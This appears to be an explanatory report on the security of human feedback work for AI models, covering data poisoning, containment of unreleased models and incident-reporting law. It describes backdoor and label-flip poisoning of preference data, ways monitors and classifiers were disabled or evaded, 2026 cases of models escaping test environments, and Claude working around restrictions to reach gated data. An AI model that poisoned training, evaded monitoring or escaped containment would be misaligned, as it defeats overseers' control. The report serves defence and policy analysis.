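In September 2026, Cox reported that several contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. One contractor had seen colleagues use AI "all the time" and said "tons" of them, in a group of thousands, had been caught. Two of the contractors Cox interviewed worked for Mercor, which said its contracts forbid this and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done it.

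The dismissed contractor who spoke to Cox wanted "a little boost" in a job that gave them no joy. They were not trying to damage anything, but their feedback could still have made the model worse. OpenAI was paying for human judgement and getting another model's opinion, including any errors and habits that model had. If many workers used the same chatbot, they would also tend to make similar mistakes, and honest feedback cancels out shared mistakes much less effectively than random ones.

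The dismissals show that OpenAI's contractors were checking for AI-written feedback and catching some people, but not how much got through before then or was never noticed. One contractor said that colleagues often posted examples in Slack to ask whether they were AI, and that the answer was usually yes. An internal document told reviewers not to use AI-detection software, because it was unreliable, and to judge the overall pattern of someone's work instead. Signs included repeated words, typical AI punctuation and suspiciously fast completion. The document also told reviewers not to explain their suspicions, since this would teach people what to hide.

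A contractor told Cox about deliberately picking bad answers, which is the simplest form of malicious poisoning. The contractor's account is the only evidence that this happened, and Cox did not report any effect on a model. Based on the arithmetic of reversed labels, honest raters would probably have outweighed the sabotage.

A planted backdoor is different because other workers' feedback doesn't counteract it. Neither the dismissals nor this contractor's account involves a backdoor, but a successful one would be hard to document because the model would behave normally for anyone who didn't know the trigger.

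### Checks on feedback and how they fail

Developers already need to check feedback for carelessness, and the same checks offer some protection against sabotage. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which describes a large published set of comparisons, explains its checks in unusual detail. The researchers and their vendor trained the raters, gave them attention tests, and let a group begin the main work only after it had passed at least 85% of those tests. During the main phase, raters had to explain 28% of their choices in writing. The project removed more than 350 people who failed several checks. It treated copied explanations and suspected AI use as adversarial behaviour, although the OpenAI cases suggest that people often do these things just to save effort.

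#### Test items

Test items, sometimes called golden questions, are tasks with a known answer that the developer mixes in with the real work. They are good at catching people who click at random. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) points out that they are harder to write for comparisons, because there is often no agreed right answer. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) similarly notes that two careful raters can disagree about which answer is better without either being wrong.

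A developer can test workers using only pairs where one answer is obviously worse, but a saboteur will recognise those as easily as anyone else. Someone planting a backdoor doesn't need to recognise the tests, because they reverse labels only on prompts containing their trigger, and the developer's test items won't contain it.

#### Several raters for each comparison

A developer can have three people judge each pair and take the majority's choice. If 5% of the workers are malicious and the developer assigns pairs at random, at least two of the three will be malicious for only 0.7% of pairs. If honest workers are always right, the majority can be wrong only on those pairs.

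Honest workers sometimes disagree, however, which gives a single saboteur more influence. If each honest worker picks the better answer 75% of the time, the majority of three will be wrong in about 16% of cases. If a saboteur who always votes for the worse answer replaces one of them, the error rate rises to 44%, because the majority is then wrong whenever either honest worker makes a mistake. Overlap works best against the kind of backdoor tested in 2023, where one answer is plainly harmful and honest workers would rarely disagree. It also triples the cost of rating, a strong reason for developers not to use it everywhere.

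#### Looking for unusual raters

Another option is to flag workers whose choices differ too much from everyone else's. This should catch someone who always picks the worst answer, but it is much less likely to catch someone who does so occasionally. In 2022, Anthropic's workers agreed with its researchers about 63% of the time. A worker at that average who then reversed 5% of their labels would agree about 61.7% of the time. Even over 1,000 comparisons, chance alone would move the figure by up to about three points in either direction. Reversing so few labels does limit the attack, since 5% of 2,500 comparisons is only 125.

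A stricter filter would catch more saboteurs, but it would also remove honest people with unusual views. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the least consistent raters from existing data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Those raters may have been careless or had no settled opinion, but either way, removing them changed what a model would have learned about harm.

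#### Limits on each worker

A cap on how much of the data one person can supply limits that person's influence. If an attack needs 5% of the comparisons, a cap of 0.1% means that at least 50 people must take part. If it needs only a few hundred comparisons, the cap has to be an absolute number, and a very low one. A limit of 50 comparisons would force someone who needed 250 to recruit four accomplices or open four more accounts. It would also stop the best workers from doing most of the work. Caps depend on vendors knowing who their workers are, because one person with 20 accounts has 20 times the limit.

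#### Changes to training and testing

Some training methods are meant to tolerate wrong labels, but they have not been very effective against deliberately wrong ones. Fu and colleagues tested one designed for noisy preferences and found that it reduced the average damage only from 30.0 to 28.6 points on their scale. A different method, which was not designed for this purpose, reduced it to 22.7. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes methods designed to withstand a limited number of malicious flips. These methods require an assumption about how many labels the attacker can flip, which a developer doesn't know.

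A developer might also test a suspected worker's data by training a small model on it alone, but this could give false reassurance. In the experiments with German answers, the poisoned lists did nothing until the researchers mixed them with clean ones. A safer test would compare a model trained on all the data with one trained on everything except that worker's contributions. This takes far more computing power, and the developer would still have to guess the trigger to see the difference.

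#### Separating prompts from judgements

Rando and Tramèr suggested in a footnote the simpler precaution of having one person write the prompt and another rank the answers. Anthropic had let the same person do both in 2022 because the results were good enough. An honest second worker who sees a strange word and a harmful answer has no reason to prefer that answer, so the attack fails unless the second worker is also malicious.

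An attack becomes much harder if one worker writes the prompt and another, chosen at random, judges the answers. To control both roles in 5% of comparisons, attackers would need about 22% of the workforce, since 0.22 × 0.22 ≈ 0.05. In a pool of 50,000, that is roughly 11,200 people instead of 2,500. If 250 poisoned comparisons were enough and everyone wrote 100 prompts, the number of attackers needed would rise from three to about 350. Workers could still hold live conversations with the model, because the developer can save each pair of answers and send it to someone else to judge afterwards.

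## Ways to contain a model while people outside help train it

Having one worker write the prompts and another judge the answers makes a model harder to corrupt, but either worker could still misuse the model or copy its output. To prevent that, a developer has to limit which models workers can reach, what they can ask, and how long their access lasts. Most of these controls are ordinary computer security measures. The evidence for them comes mainly from finished models that developers had held back and from tests of models before release. There is no known public test of these controls on feedback workers using a partly trained checkpoint.

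### Published frameworks

The closest published guide is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. It examines the risks of letting outside evaluators use models that developers keep closed. Evaluators are organisations such as METR that test what a model can do and how safe it is. Its authors held three online workshops in late 2025 and consulted 39 experts, some of them from AI companies. Google supported the project.

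Their matrix rates seven kinds of access against eight risks. A rating is high if the harm would be much harder to cause without the access, medium if the access helps substantially, and low if it helps only indirectly. Three kinds of access matter most here.

| Risk | Asking questions | Reading the model's internals | Changing the model's internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing the model | Medium | High | Medium |
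| Learning enough to build a similar one | Low | Medium | Not applicable |
| Altering the model | Not applicable | Not applicable | High |
| Getting past its safeguards | High | Medium | High |
| Using it to cause real harm | Medium | Medium | High |
| Exposing information by accident | Low | High | Medium |
| Stolen credentials | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access that outlasts the job | Medium | Not applicable | High |

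The matrix doesn't fully fit feedback workers, because it marks altering the model as irrelevant for someone who can only ask questions. That is true of an evaluator whose conversations the developer doesn't train on, but a feedback worker with the same access also has some of the influence in the last column. The ratings are expert judgements that the authors call indicative, and a few of their examples are debatable. For instance, they present the LLaMA leak as an accident with no adversary, although somebody posted the weights deliberately.

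Hurel and colleagues also describe how small failures can lead to large ones. An attacker might use a document exposed by mistake to obtain a credential, then use the credential to get deeper into the developer's systems. Bloomberg reported that the group that found Claude Mythos Preview started this way, with a name format from the Mercor breach.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024), from the American research organisation RAND, deals only with theft of the weights. It defines five security levels, each by the kind of attacker that a developer at that level could probably stop.

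| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable governments | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Those governments' top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

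RAND considered SL5 "currently not possible", according to Blockchain News, and thought that reaching it would probably take government help.

Anthropic adopted its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections with Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), one part covers misuse, which the blocking classifiers address, and the other covers theft of the model's weights by attackers who don't work for a government.

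Anthropic narrowed its security standard on 14 May 2025 by changing a footnote. The standard now excludes sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a government from the threats it covers. Previously, it explicitly excluded only insiders who were both highly sophisticated and compromised by a state. Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. An ordinary feedback worker has neither, so the standard still covers a worker who tries to steal a model alone or for a criminal gang. It doesn't cover a worker whom a government has planted at a vendor.

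Mowshowitz objected that in August 2026 Anthropic was still at ASL-3, which does not cover attacks by governments, even though the theft of its internal Model 2 would be extremely bad. Anthropic recommends stronger security for the industry as a whole. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that Anthropic's February 2026 policy calls for protection against insiders, including the chief executive, and names RAND's SL4. Anthropic has said that stopping state-level attackers from misusing its models would be difficult or impossible for one company. Even if that is true, one company could have prevented many of the failures in feedback work.

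### Choosing the checkpoint

The developer can reduce what any later failure would expose by choosing a checkpoint that has already had safety training and is no more capable than the feedback task requires. Someone judging whether an email sounds polite doesn't need a model that can find flaws in operating systems. The developer can keep checkpoints without safety training for a small group that it has vetted itself. Hurel and colleagues recommend similar tiers of access for evaluators, based on their clearance or the scope of their work.

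Feedback on older or weaker checkpoints is less useful, but Anthropic's 2022 experiment with newer comparisons doesn't show how much a developer would lose by withholding its latest checkpoint from outside workers.

### Saved answers and live conversation

For ordinary comparisons of model answers, the developer can generate the answers itself and send workers only the text. Workers then can't ask for help with a weapon, choose prompts that are useful for distillation, or plant a backdoor trigger in a prompt. The developer can also screen the answers with its classifiers first and keep the dangerous ones in-house.

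Another advantage of a platform that displays saved text is that it needs no connection to the model. A flaw like the one that gave contractors an API key would then expose the saved answers and instructions, but would not let anyone use a model.

Saved answers don't work well for red-teaming or for long tasks in which each request depends on the last reply. The developer could collect workers' prompts and return the answers in a daily batch, but a ten-turn conversation would then take ten days. A better option is to reserve live conversation for the work that needs it. The Next Web reported that most workers on Anthropic's platforms had open conversations, but it is doubtful that most of their tasks required them.

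### Vetting workers and vendors

Vetting can stop people who use false identities or have a relevant criminal record. Anthropic conceded that many of its vendors couldn't have screened out even unsophisticated attackers. There is no public evidence of how many attackers better checks would catch. A government can give a recruit a real passport and a clean record, and someone who passes every check may decide a year later to sell conversations.

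Screening is also inefficient when attackers are rare. Suppose five of 50,000 applicants are dangerous, and a check detects 80% of them but wrongly rejects 1% of everyone else. The check would stop four attackers and turn away about 500 honest people. On a red-teaming project with 300 applicants, the same check would wrongly reject about three, which is much easier to justify. Developers should probably reserve the most intrusive checks for people who will use the most dangerous models.

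The vendor's security needs vetting too. Hurel and colleagues suggest assessing an evaluator's security before giving it access. A similar assessment of vendors might have missed the malicious library that let hackers into Mercor, but trying to open Scale AI's project documents without logging in would have shown that they didn't require a login.

#### What vetting costs the workers

Katya, the Mercor worker, agreed to a background check and monitoring software for a project that stopped two days after she started. If an identity check takes 20 minutes, 50,000 people will spend almost 17,000 hours on it. At $15 an hour, that time is worth $250,000, and they may not be paid for it if the check comes before the contract.

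Some checks also collect biometric data, such as measurements of a person's face. Typically, the worker photographs a passport and records a short video, and software converts the face in each into a list of numbers and compares the two lists. If the vendor keeps the images, hackers who break in for a developer's secrets can also take the images of workers' passports and faces, and workers can't change their faces as they could a stolen password.

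Vendors could delete the images and keep only the result of the check, but that would make it harder to spot rejected applicants who reapply, or one person who opens 20 accounts to get around a limit on their influence. Keeping only the lists of numbers that represent each face would allow these comparisons and expose less than a passport scan, though a thief with compatible software might still use them to identify people. For workers who only rate saved answers, a developer could reasonably skip the face scan and accept a few duplicate accounts.

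Hurel and colleagues recommend that evaluators get only as much information about a model as their work requires. Vendors should apply the same principle to information about workers.

### Credentials and addresses

When an approved worker opens a task, the developer's server can issue a temporary token that specifies the worker, the project, the permitted model and an expiry time. The server checks these details each time a message arrives and refuses requests for any other model, even from someone who knows where that model is.

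This would have addressed the main weakness in the Mythos Preview case. Short expiry times also help. The contractors could reach that model for about two weeks. A token that expired after eight hours would have limited a single theft to at most eight hours of access, although someone who could repeat the theft could have taken a new token each day.

The developer has to keep its list of permissions up to date, and a mistake can lock honest workers out in the middle of a task. Otherwise the burden is modest, because companies already use software of this kind to control access to files and databases. Hurel and colleagues consider credential management essential for every kind of access, since a stolen credential makes all the other risks worse.

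Unguessable addresses provide a little more protection. If someone knows the usual format and can narrow a model's address down to 20 possible names and 60 possible dates, there are only 1,200 combinations to try. A random address of 128 bits has

2¹²⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸

possibilities, far too many to search. Random addresses cost almost nothing, but anyone who sees one can pass it on, so the server still has to check permissions. It should also return the same error for a model that doesn't exist and one that the person may not use. Otherwise, people could discover unreleased models by guessing, even if they couldn't get in.

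### Classifiers and logs

A worker with permission to use a model can still ask it for something dangerous. Anthropic's tests and its public contest are good evidence that blocking classifiers, when running, make it much harder for such requests to succeed. In May 2025 the company listed "Real-time classifier guards consistent across environments" among the measures that met its standard for third-party environments, but its feedback platforms lacked the classifiers starting that same month.

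The flag that caused the gap turned off both blocking and logging. A safer system would have the classifier send each verdict to two separate programs, one that decides whether to block the message and another that logs the verdict. Staff could then turn off blocking for a red-teaming project and still log the classifier's verdicts. Turning off logging would require a separate permission from a different person.

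Two simple tests would probably have exposed the gap. Once a day, the developer could send a message through each platform that the classifiers should always block, and raise an alarm if the model answered. It could also raise an alarm if a platform stopped producing alerts. Anthropic's later search flagged 440 transcripts from feedback workers over eleven months, or about 40 a month. If the ordinary classifiers would have flagged transcripts at a similar rate, a month without alerts should have looked strange.

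Anthropic expected its classifiers to need only a moderate amount of extra computing. False alarms may be a greater nuisance than the extra computing. If the classifiers had wrongly blocked one exchange in 1,000, they would have interrupted 133,000 of the 133 million exchanges, or about 400 a day. The logs also need protection because they collect the most dangerous answers in one place.

Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents still had comparable weaknesses in August 2026. According to Mowshowitz, the company acknowledged that some simple methods could disable the monitoring. A METR employee who tested the system found several new vulnerabilities, all less severe than the ones Anthropic already knew about.

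### Rate limits

A cap on messages mainly slows distillation. A busy worker might make 133 exchanges a day, so a cap of 200 a day would seldom affect honest workers. Collecting 10,000 exchanges would take one person 50 days under that cap, while a program using an unrestricted key would need less than six hours. Fifty people working together could still finish in a day, so the developer also has to look for accounts that send related requests.

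The developer's own servers have to enforce the cap. If only the feedback platform does, anyone who steals the platform's key can ignore it.

Query caps do very little to stop someone seeking help with a weapon, since Anthropic thought an amateur might make progress with dozens of queries. They also interfere with red-teamers who use software to try thousands of versions of an attack. A developer could give those projects a higher limit, but that would reduce protection where the requests are most dangerous.

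### Ending access

Feedback projects often stop suddenly, and a vendor may forget to close people's accounts. If it forgets 1% of 50,000 accounts, 500 people can still use the model. Hurel and colleagues recommend credentials that expire automatically, along with end-of-contract checklists and searches for dormant accounts. With automatic expiry, accounts close unless someone renews them, so the vendor doesn't have to remember to close them. The main drawback is that some workers will lose access when a project runs longer than planned.

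In an emergency, the developer needs to be able to cut off one person or project without stopping everyone else. OpenAI suspended all of its roughly 300 Sora testers because of about 20 protesters. Anthropic closed the route to Mythos Preview the day it learned the route existed, but only after an outside tip.

### Protecting the weights

Feedback workers never need the model's weights, but the servers that answer their messages do. The developer needs further barriers between the feedback platform and the weight files in case an attacker breaks into the platform.

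One way to contain a model is to run it on an isolated network. The platform sends text to the model's servers through a single monitored connection and gets text back. Those servers can't connect to the internet, and employees can't log in to them from an ordinary laptop. This would make it harder for malicious code like that in the Mercor breach to send out whatever it found. It would also make routine work harder for engineers, who would need an approved channel even to install a software library.

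Developers sometimes have good reason to move weights, for instance to another data centre. ASL-3 includes two-party authorisation for sensitive actions. An engineer might ask to transfer particular files to a particular place, and a colleague would have to approve the request before the system allowed the transfer. One dishonest employee or stolen account would then not be enough to steal the weights. If 1% of the possible approvers were compromised and the system chose one at random, a thief's request would reach an accomplice only 1% of the time. The rule delays urgent work, and it gives much less protection if people approve requests without reading them.

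#### Limits on outgoing data

A third barrier takes advantage of the size of the weights. AI for Less Suffering, a site that collects evidence about AI, quotes Anthropic's statement that limits on outgoing traffic can "leverage model weight size to create a security advantage". Suppose a model has one trillion weights (also called parameters), each stored in two bytes. The file is

1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes (TB).

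If the network lets out no more than 10 megabytes (MB) a second, copying the file takes

2,000,000,000,000 / 10,000,000 = 200,000 seconds,

or about 56 hours. A thief who first compressed each weight to four bits, as someone had done with the leaked Mistral model, would have only a quarter as much to move.

| Limit on all outgoing data | Time to copy 2 TB | Time to copy the compressed 0.5 TB |
|---|---|---|
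| 100 MB a second | 5.6 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 10 MB a second | 56 hours | 14 hours |
| 1 MB a second | 23 days | 5.8 days |
| 0.1 MB a second | 231 days | 58 days |

Feedback work would fit under a strict data rate limit. If each of the 133 million replies on Anthropic's platforms had been 4,000 bytes long, or about 700 words, they would have averaged 18 kilobytes a second over the eleven months. A limit of 1 megabyte a second would be more than 50 times that average, which leaves room for busy periods.

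The limit has to apply to all the servers together. If 100 servers could each send 10 MB a second, a thief controlling them all could take 2 TB in 33 minutes. The developer also has to notice the theft while it is happening. Anthropic took about two weeks to learn that outsiders were using Mythos Preview. A theft of 2 TB would take longer than that only if the limit were under 1.7 MB a second, or about 0.4 MB a second for the compressed copy.

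These bandwidth limits don't prevent distillation, because transcripts are much smaller than model weights. At 10 MB a second, 10,000 transcripts of 20,000 bytes each (200 MB in total) could be copied out in 20 seconds.

### Changes after models reached outside systems

During security tests in 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic reached real computer systems outside the companies. Feedback workers were not involved, but some now rate AI agents that can run programs, and such an agent could similarly reach outside systems from a vendor's network.

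The OpenAI incident in July involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that the company didn't intend to release. In an August technical report, OpenAI described two rounds of changes. On 5 and 6 July, after its models had compromised an internal service, it revoked their credentials, removed a shared credential from new jobs, and restricted the requests models could make. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and models reached the internet by another route the next day. Tightening credentials was sensible, but it clearly wasn't enough to contain these models.

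OpenAI's later plan includes alignment work, stronger network protections throughout the company's research systems, tighter confinement of the programs that models run, and regular automated security tests. The company is also expanding its monitoring of models' written reasoning and centralising incident response.

The change to incident response may matter as much as the technical ones, because good logs will not help much if the person reading them sees no reason to stop the work. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and investigators traced the activity to a test, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. The models got out on 8 July, and OpenAI did not detect the suspicious activity that led it to discover the break-in until 19 July.

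Anthropic had relied mostly on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August. After its own incidents, it paused outside security tests of unreleased models. It resumed them after asking testers to follow new rules:

- By default, the model runs in a sealed environment that can connect only to the model's own API. The API keys stay outside it.
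- Testers check the environment before every evaluation and have the model try to escape under close supervision.
- Each prompt tells the model which systems it may touch. A monitor watches the run and ends it if the model goes further.

By September, Anthropic was describing these rules as requirements for partners who test unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking. It plans to extend the guidance beyond evaluations, starting with partners who use Mythos 5. Including feedback vendors should be an obvious next step, especially for the rule about keys, since contractors had already obtained a key through a feedback platform.

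Inside the company, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks a model's escape attempts before they take effect, ends the task, and alerts a person. It also paused riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, and some were still closed at the end of August. An earlier security effort, begun in April, had reduced the number of accounts with standing access to weights or customer data and set computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

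In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Claude sometimes worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. The company said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the security incidents it had reported earlier. It briefed the White House and notified each agency involved.

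### Keeping red-teaming useful

Hurel and colleagues warn that restrictions may also cause evaluators to miss risks, and that people who see only a model's answers may misunderstand what caused those answers.

Outside testers can be very good at finding jailbreaks. Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's August report that the UK AI Security Institute was much better at finding new ones than the company's other sources. Because the institute is a specialised government body, its success supports giving deep access to a few experts much more than to thousands of contractors.

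If only 300 of 50,000 workers need a version of the model with blocking turned off, the developer can limit that version to them, which reduces the number of people with access to it by more than 99%. The developer would still have to monitor those 300 carefully, because an attacker would want to be one of them. It should keep logging their use of the model, and someone who knows their assignment should check whether their questions fit it.

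### Replacing people with AI feedback

A developer can avoid some of these problems by having a model give the feedback. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic's researchers had a model use written principles to decide which of two answers was less harmful, while people still compared answers for helpfulness. This reduces how much dangerous text outsiders see. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer also doesn't need to vet outside workers for the harmlessness comparisons or risk one of them taking those transcripts to a competitor.

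An AI judge tends to repeat its mistakes, which reinforcement learning can exploit. If an attacker corrupts the judge's training data, the damage can spread to every model that learns from the judge.

People therefore still have to check the judge's work. Checking 2% of a million comparisons means reading answers from 20,000 of them, but the developer can choose which ones and assign the most sensitive to its own staff. The judge works best on questions that people have already settled, such as whether an answer follows a clear rule, and is less suitable when the developer needs to learn what a good answer looks like in law or medicine. Some AI companies were paying lawyers $400 an hour for that kind of work in 2026, which suggests they had not found a model that could replace them.

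## What the law requires before a model is released

Developers themselves choose most of the protections around feedback work. The main legal requirements come from California's SB 53, the European Union's AI Act, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The California and EU rules both deal specifically with unreleased model weights, but neither clearly requires a developer to report that an outsider has used an unreleased model without permission.

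### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES, 2025), which receives reports under the law. The law (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, about 180 times as many as the largest LLaMA model needed. The strictest duties apply to "large frontier developers", those with revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

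Each large developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The framework has to cover the developer's cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties", which includes contractors whether they count as internal or external. But the developer sets its own security standard and can be fined for failing to meet it, which gives it some reason to set a low one.

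The law applies to a company once it starts training a model of this size, and "unreleased" includes finished models that the developer is holding back. A checkpoint from early in training might not count as a frontier model, because the definition refers to computation already used. This probably matters little for feedback work, which starts after pretraining.

SB 53 does much less to regulate who may talk to an unreleased model. A developer must publish a transparency report before it deploys a new model, but giving a model to outsiders mainly to develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deployment. A developer can therefore let 50,000 feedback workers use a model before publishing anything about it. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from "internal use". The law does not define that phrase, and a vendor's workers are outside the company, so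 their feedback work may count as neither deployment nor internal use.

Developers must report "critical safety incidents", which the law limits to four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to the weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
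- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

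Only the fourth kind of incident can occur without harming anyone. If a thief copied the weights of an unreleased model, the developer would have to report it only if someone was hurt as a result.

The state's attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause doesn't mention them.

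#### Whether contractors have protection

SB 53 bars developers from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who reports a serious danger or a violation of the law to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. The law defines a covered employee as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and the definition doesn't mention contractors.

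The bill's whistleblower protections covered both employees and contractors when the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) analysed it in July 2025. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed who was eligible. Since the earlier wording included contractors and the final wording does not, a court would probably not interpret the law as covering them.

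The definition could be read to cover people whom a vendor employs directly, because it doesn't specify whose employee the person must be. But the law requires developers to post notices in their own workplaces, which suggests that the legislature meant the developers' own staff. SB 53 also preserves an older California law that protects employees in general when they report violations. Most feedback workers are contractors, so that older law would help them only if they could show that they were legally employees.

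If a contracted red-teamer had noticed that Anthropic's biological filters were off, SB 53 would not have stopped Anthropic from ending the project in response or enforcing a confidentiality agreement. The red-teamer could have used the state's public reporting system, but it is only for critical safety incidents. The Office of Emergency Services may also choose whether to review reports from the public, though it must review those from developers.

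#### Amendments and federal law

California enacted two more AI laws in September 2026. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), they set up a register of AI auditors and a system for approving independent organisations to assess AI models. WilmerHale's review of the year's legislation, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), discusses both laws and mentions no change to SB 53's definition of an incident.

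Federal law could still override the state's. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) described a House draft bill in June, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft. Both drafts would override state AI laws, but Congress is not known to have passed either.

The White House's new AI task force said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The task force then put a defence official in charge of designing a way for developers to report them. Federal agencies also published voluntary guidance on handling incidents during training.

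### The European Union's code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it treats as posing "systemic risk". They must evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and secure both the model and the computers it runs on. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a developer can meet these duties. The code is voluntary, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A developer that doesn't sign it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

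Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

The duties begin well before release. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model's training reaching 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that it will. That threshold is a tenth of California's. Signatories agree to protect a model throughout its life, until they publish or delete its weights. They must also send the EU's AI Office a "Model Report" on the model's risks and safeguards before placing it on the market, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025).

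Each signatory sets a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its protections should stop. The goal must cover insiders as well as outside attackers who don't work for a government. Anthropic's security standard excludes the most sophisticated insiders, and it is unclear whether the code permits that. The measures against insiders include background checks on employees and contractors who might get access to unreleased weights. Other measures restrict software interfaces that can read the weights, for example by limiting how much data they can send out.

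Most of these specific measures would not affect a feedback worker who can only send messages to a model. But the code's general aim covers risks from unauthorised access as well as theft. A developer that left an unreleased model open to anyone who guessed its address would struggle to argue that it had met that aim.

Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these outcomes:

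- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The code's deadlines are shorter than California's. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The code counts the theft of model weights as such a breach. This is partly inconsistent with the Act, which defines a serious incident by the harm that follows.

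These duties took effect on 2 August 2025. Hill (2025) reported in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the Commission could enforce them a year later for new models and two years later for existing ones. Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025, so the later date applies to it. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $10 billion in revenue could face a fine of $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

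### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment in March 2026. The amendment brought some key definitions into line with California's. But as Pozza, Scott and White point out in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, developers will have only 72 hours to disclose an incident. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will have the power to write further rules, so it could clarify how the law applies to feedback platforms without waiting for the legislature.

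The final version of New York's RAISE Act leaves out whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It therefore gives feedback workers no more protection than California's SB 53 does.

### Applying the rules to the two Anthropic cases

The contractors who used Claude Mythos Preview had access to a restricted model but not to its weights. Workers on the feedback platforms had permission to use the models, but the biological filters were off. Neither case caused any known injury. The table compares similar situations with the theft of weights, assuming that each law is in force and applies to the model.

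| Situation | California | European Union | New York, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider uses an unreleased model, with no known harm | No report required | Unclear; a report to the AI Office within five days if this is a serious cybersecurity breach | Probably no report |
| A safety filter fails for feedback workers, with no known harm | No report required | Probably no incident report, but perhaps a corrected Model Report | Probably no report |
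| Someone copies the weights, with no known harm | No report required | Probably a report to the AI Office within five days | Probably no report |
| Someone copies the weights, and a person is injured as a result | A report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days | A report to the AI Office within five days | A report to the state within 72 hours |

The Mythos Preview case fails two parts of California's test. Receiving a model's answers doesn't give a person access to its weights. Even if a court defined access more broadly, the case still wouldn't meet the test because nobody is known to have been hurt.

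California officials have already treated a more serious case as below the threshold. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Officials said SB 53 did not require a report, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities.

How EU law applies to Mythos Preview is harder to determine. Using a stolen API key is certainly a security breach, but whether it is a "serious" one is a matter of judgement. Two weeks of looking for software vulnerabilities would probably count as serious, but building websites for the same period may not. It is also unclear whether Anthropic had placed the model on the EU market by supplying it to selected partners. If it hadn't, it could argue that the Act's duties did not yet apply.

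Anthropic might have violated SB 53 by leaving the filters off, even if the gap wasn't a reportable incident. If its published framework included a commitment to run filters on every platform, doing so would have violated the framework, and therefore the law once it took effect in January 2026. The law also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and Anthropic based its February rating on an incomplete list of who could use its models without filters. But the law exempts good-faith statements that are reasonable in the circumstances. Anthropic didn't know about the gap, so the dispute would probably be over whether it was reasonable not to check.

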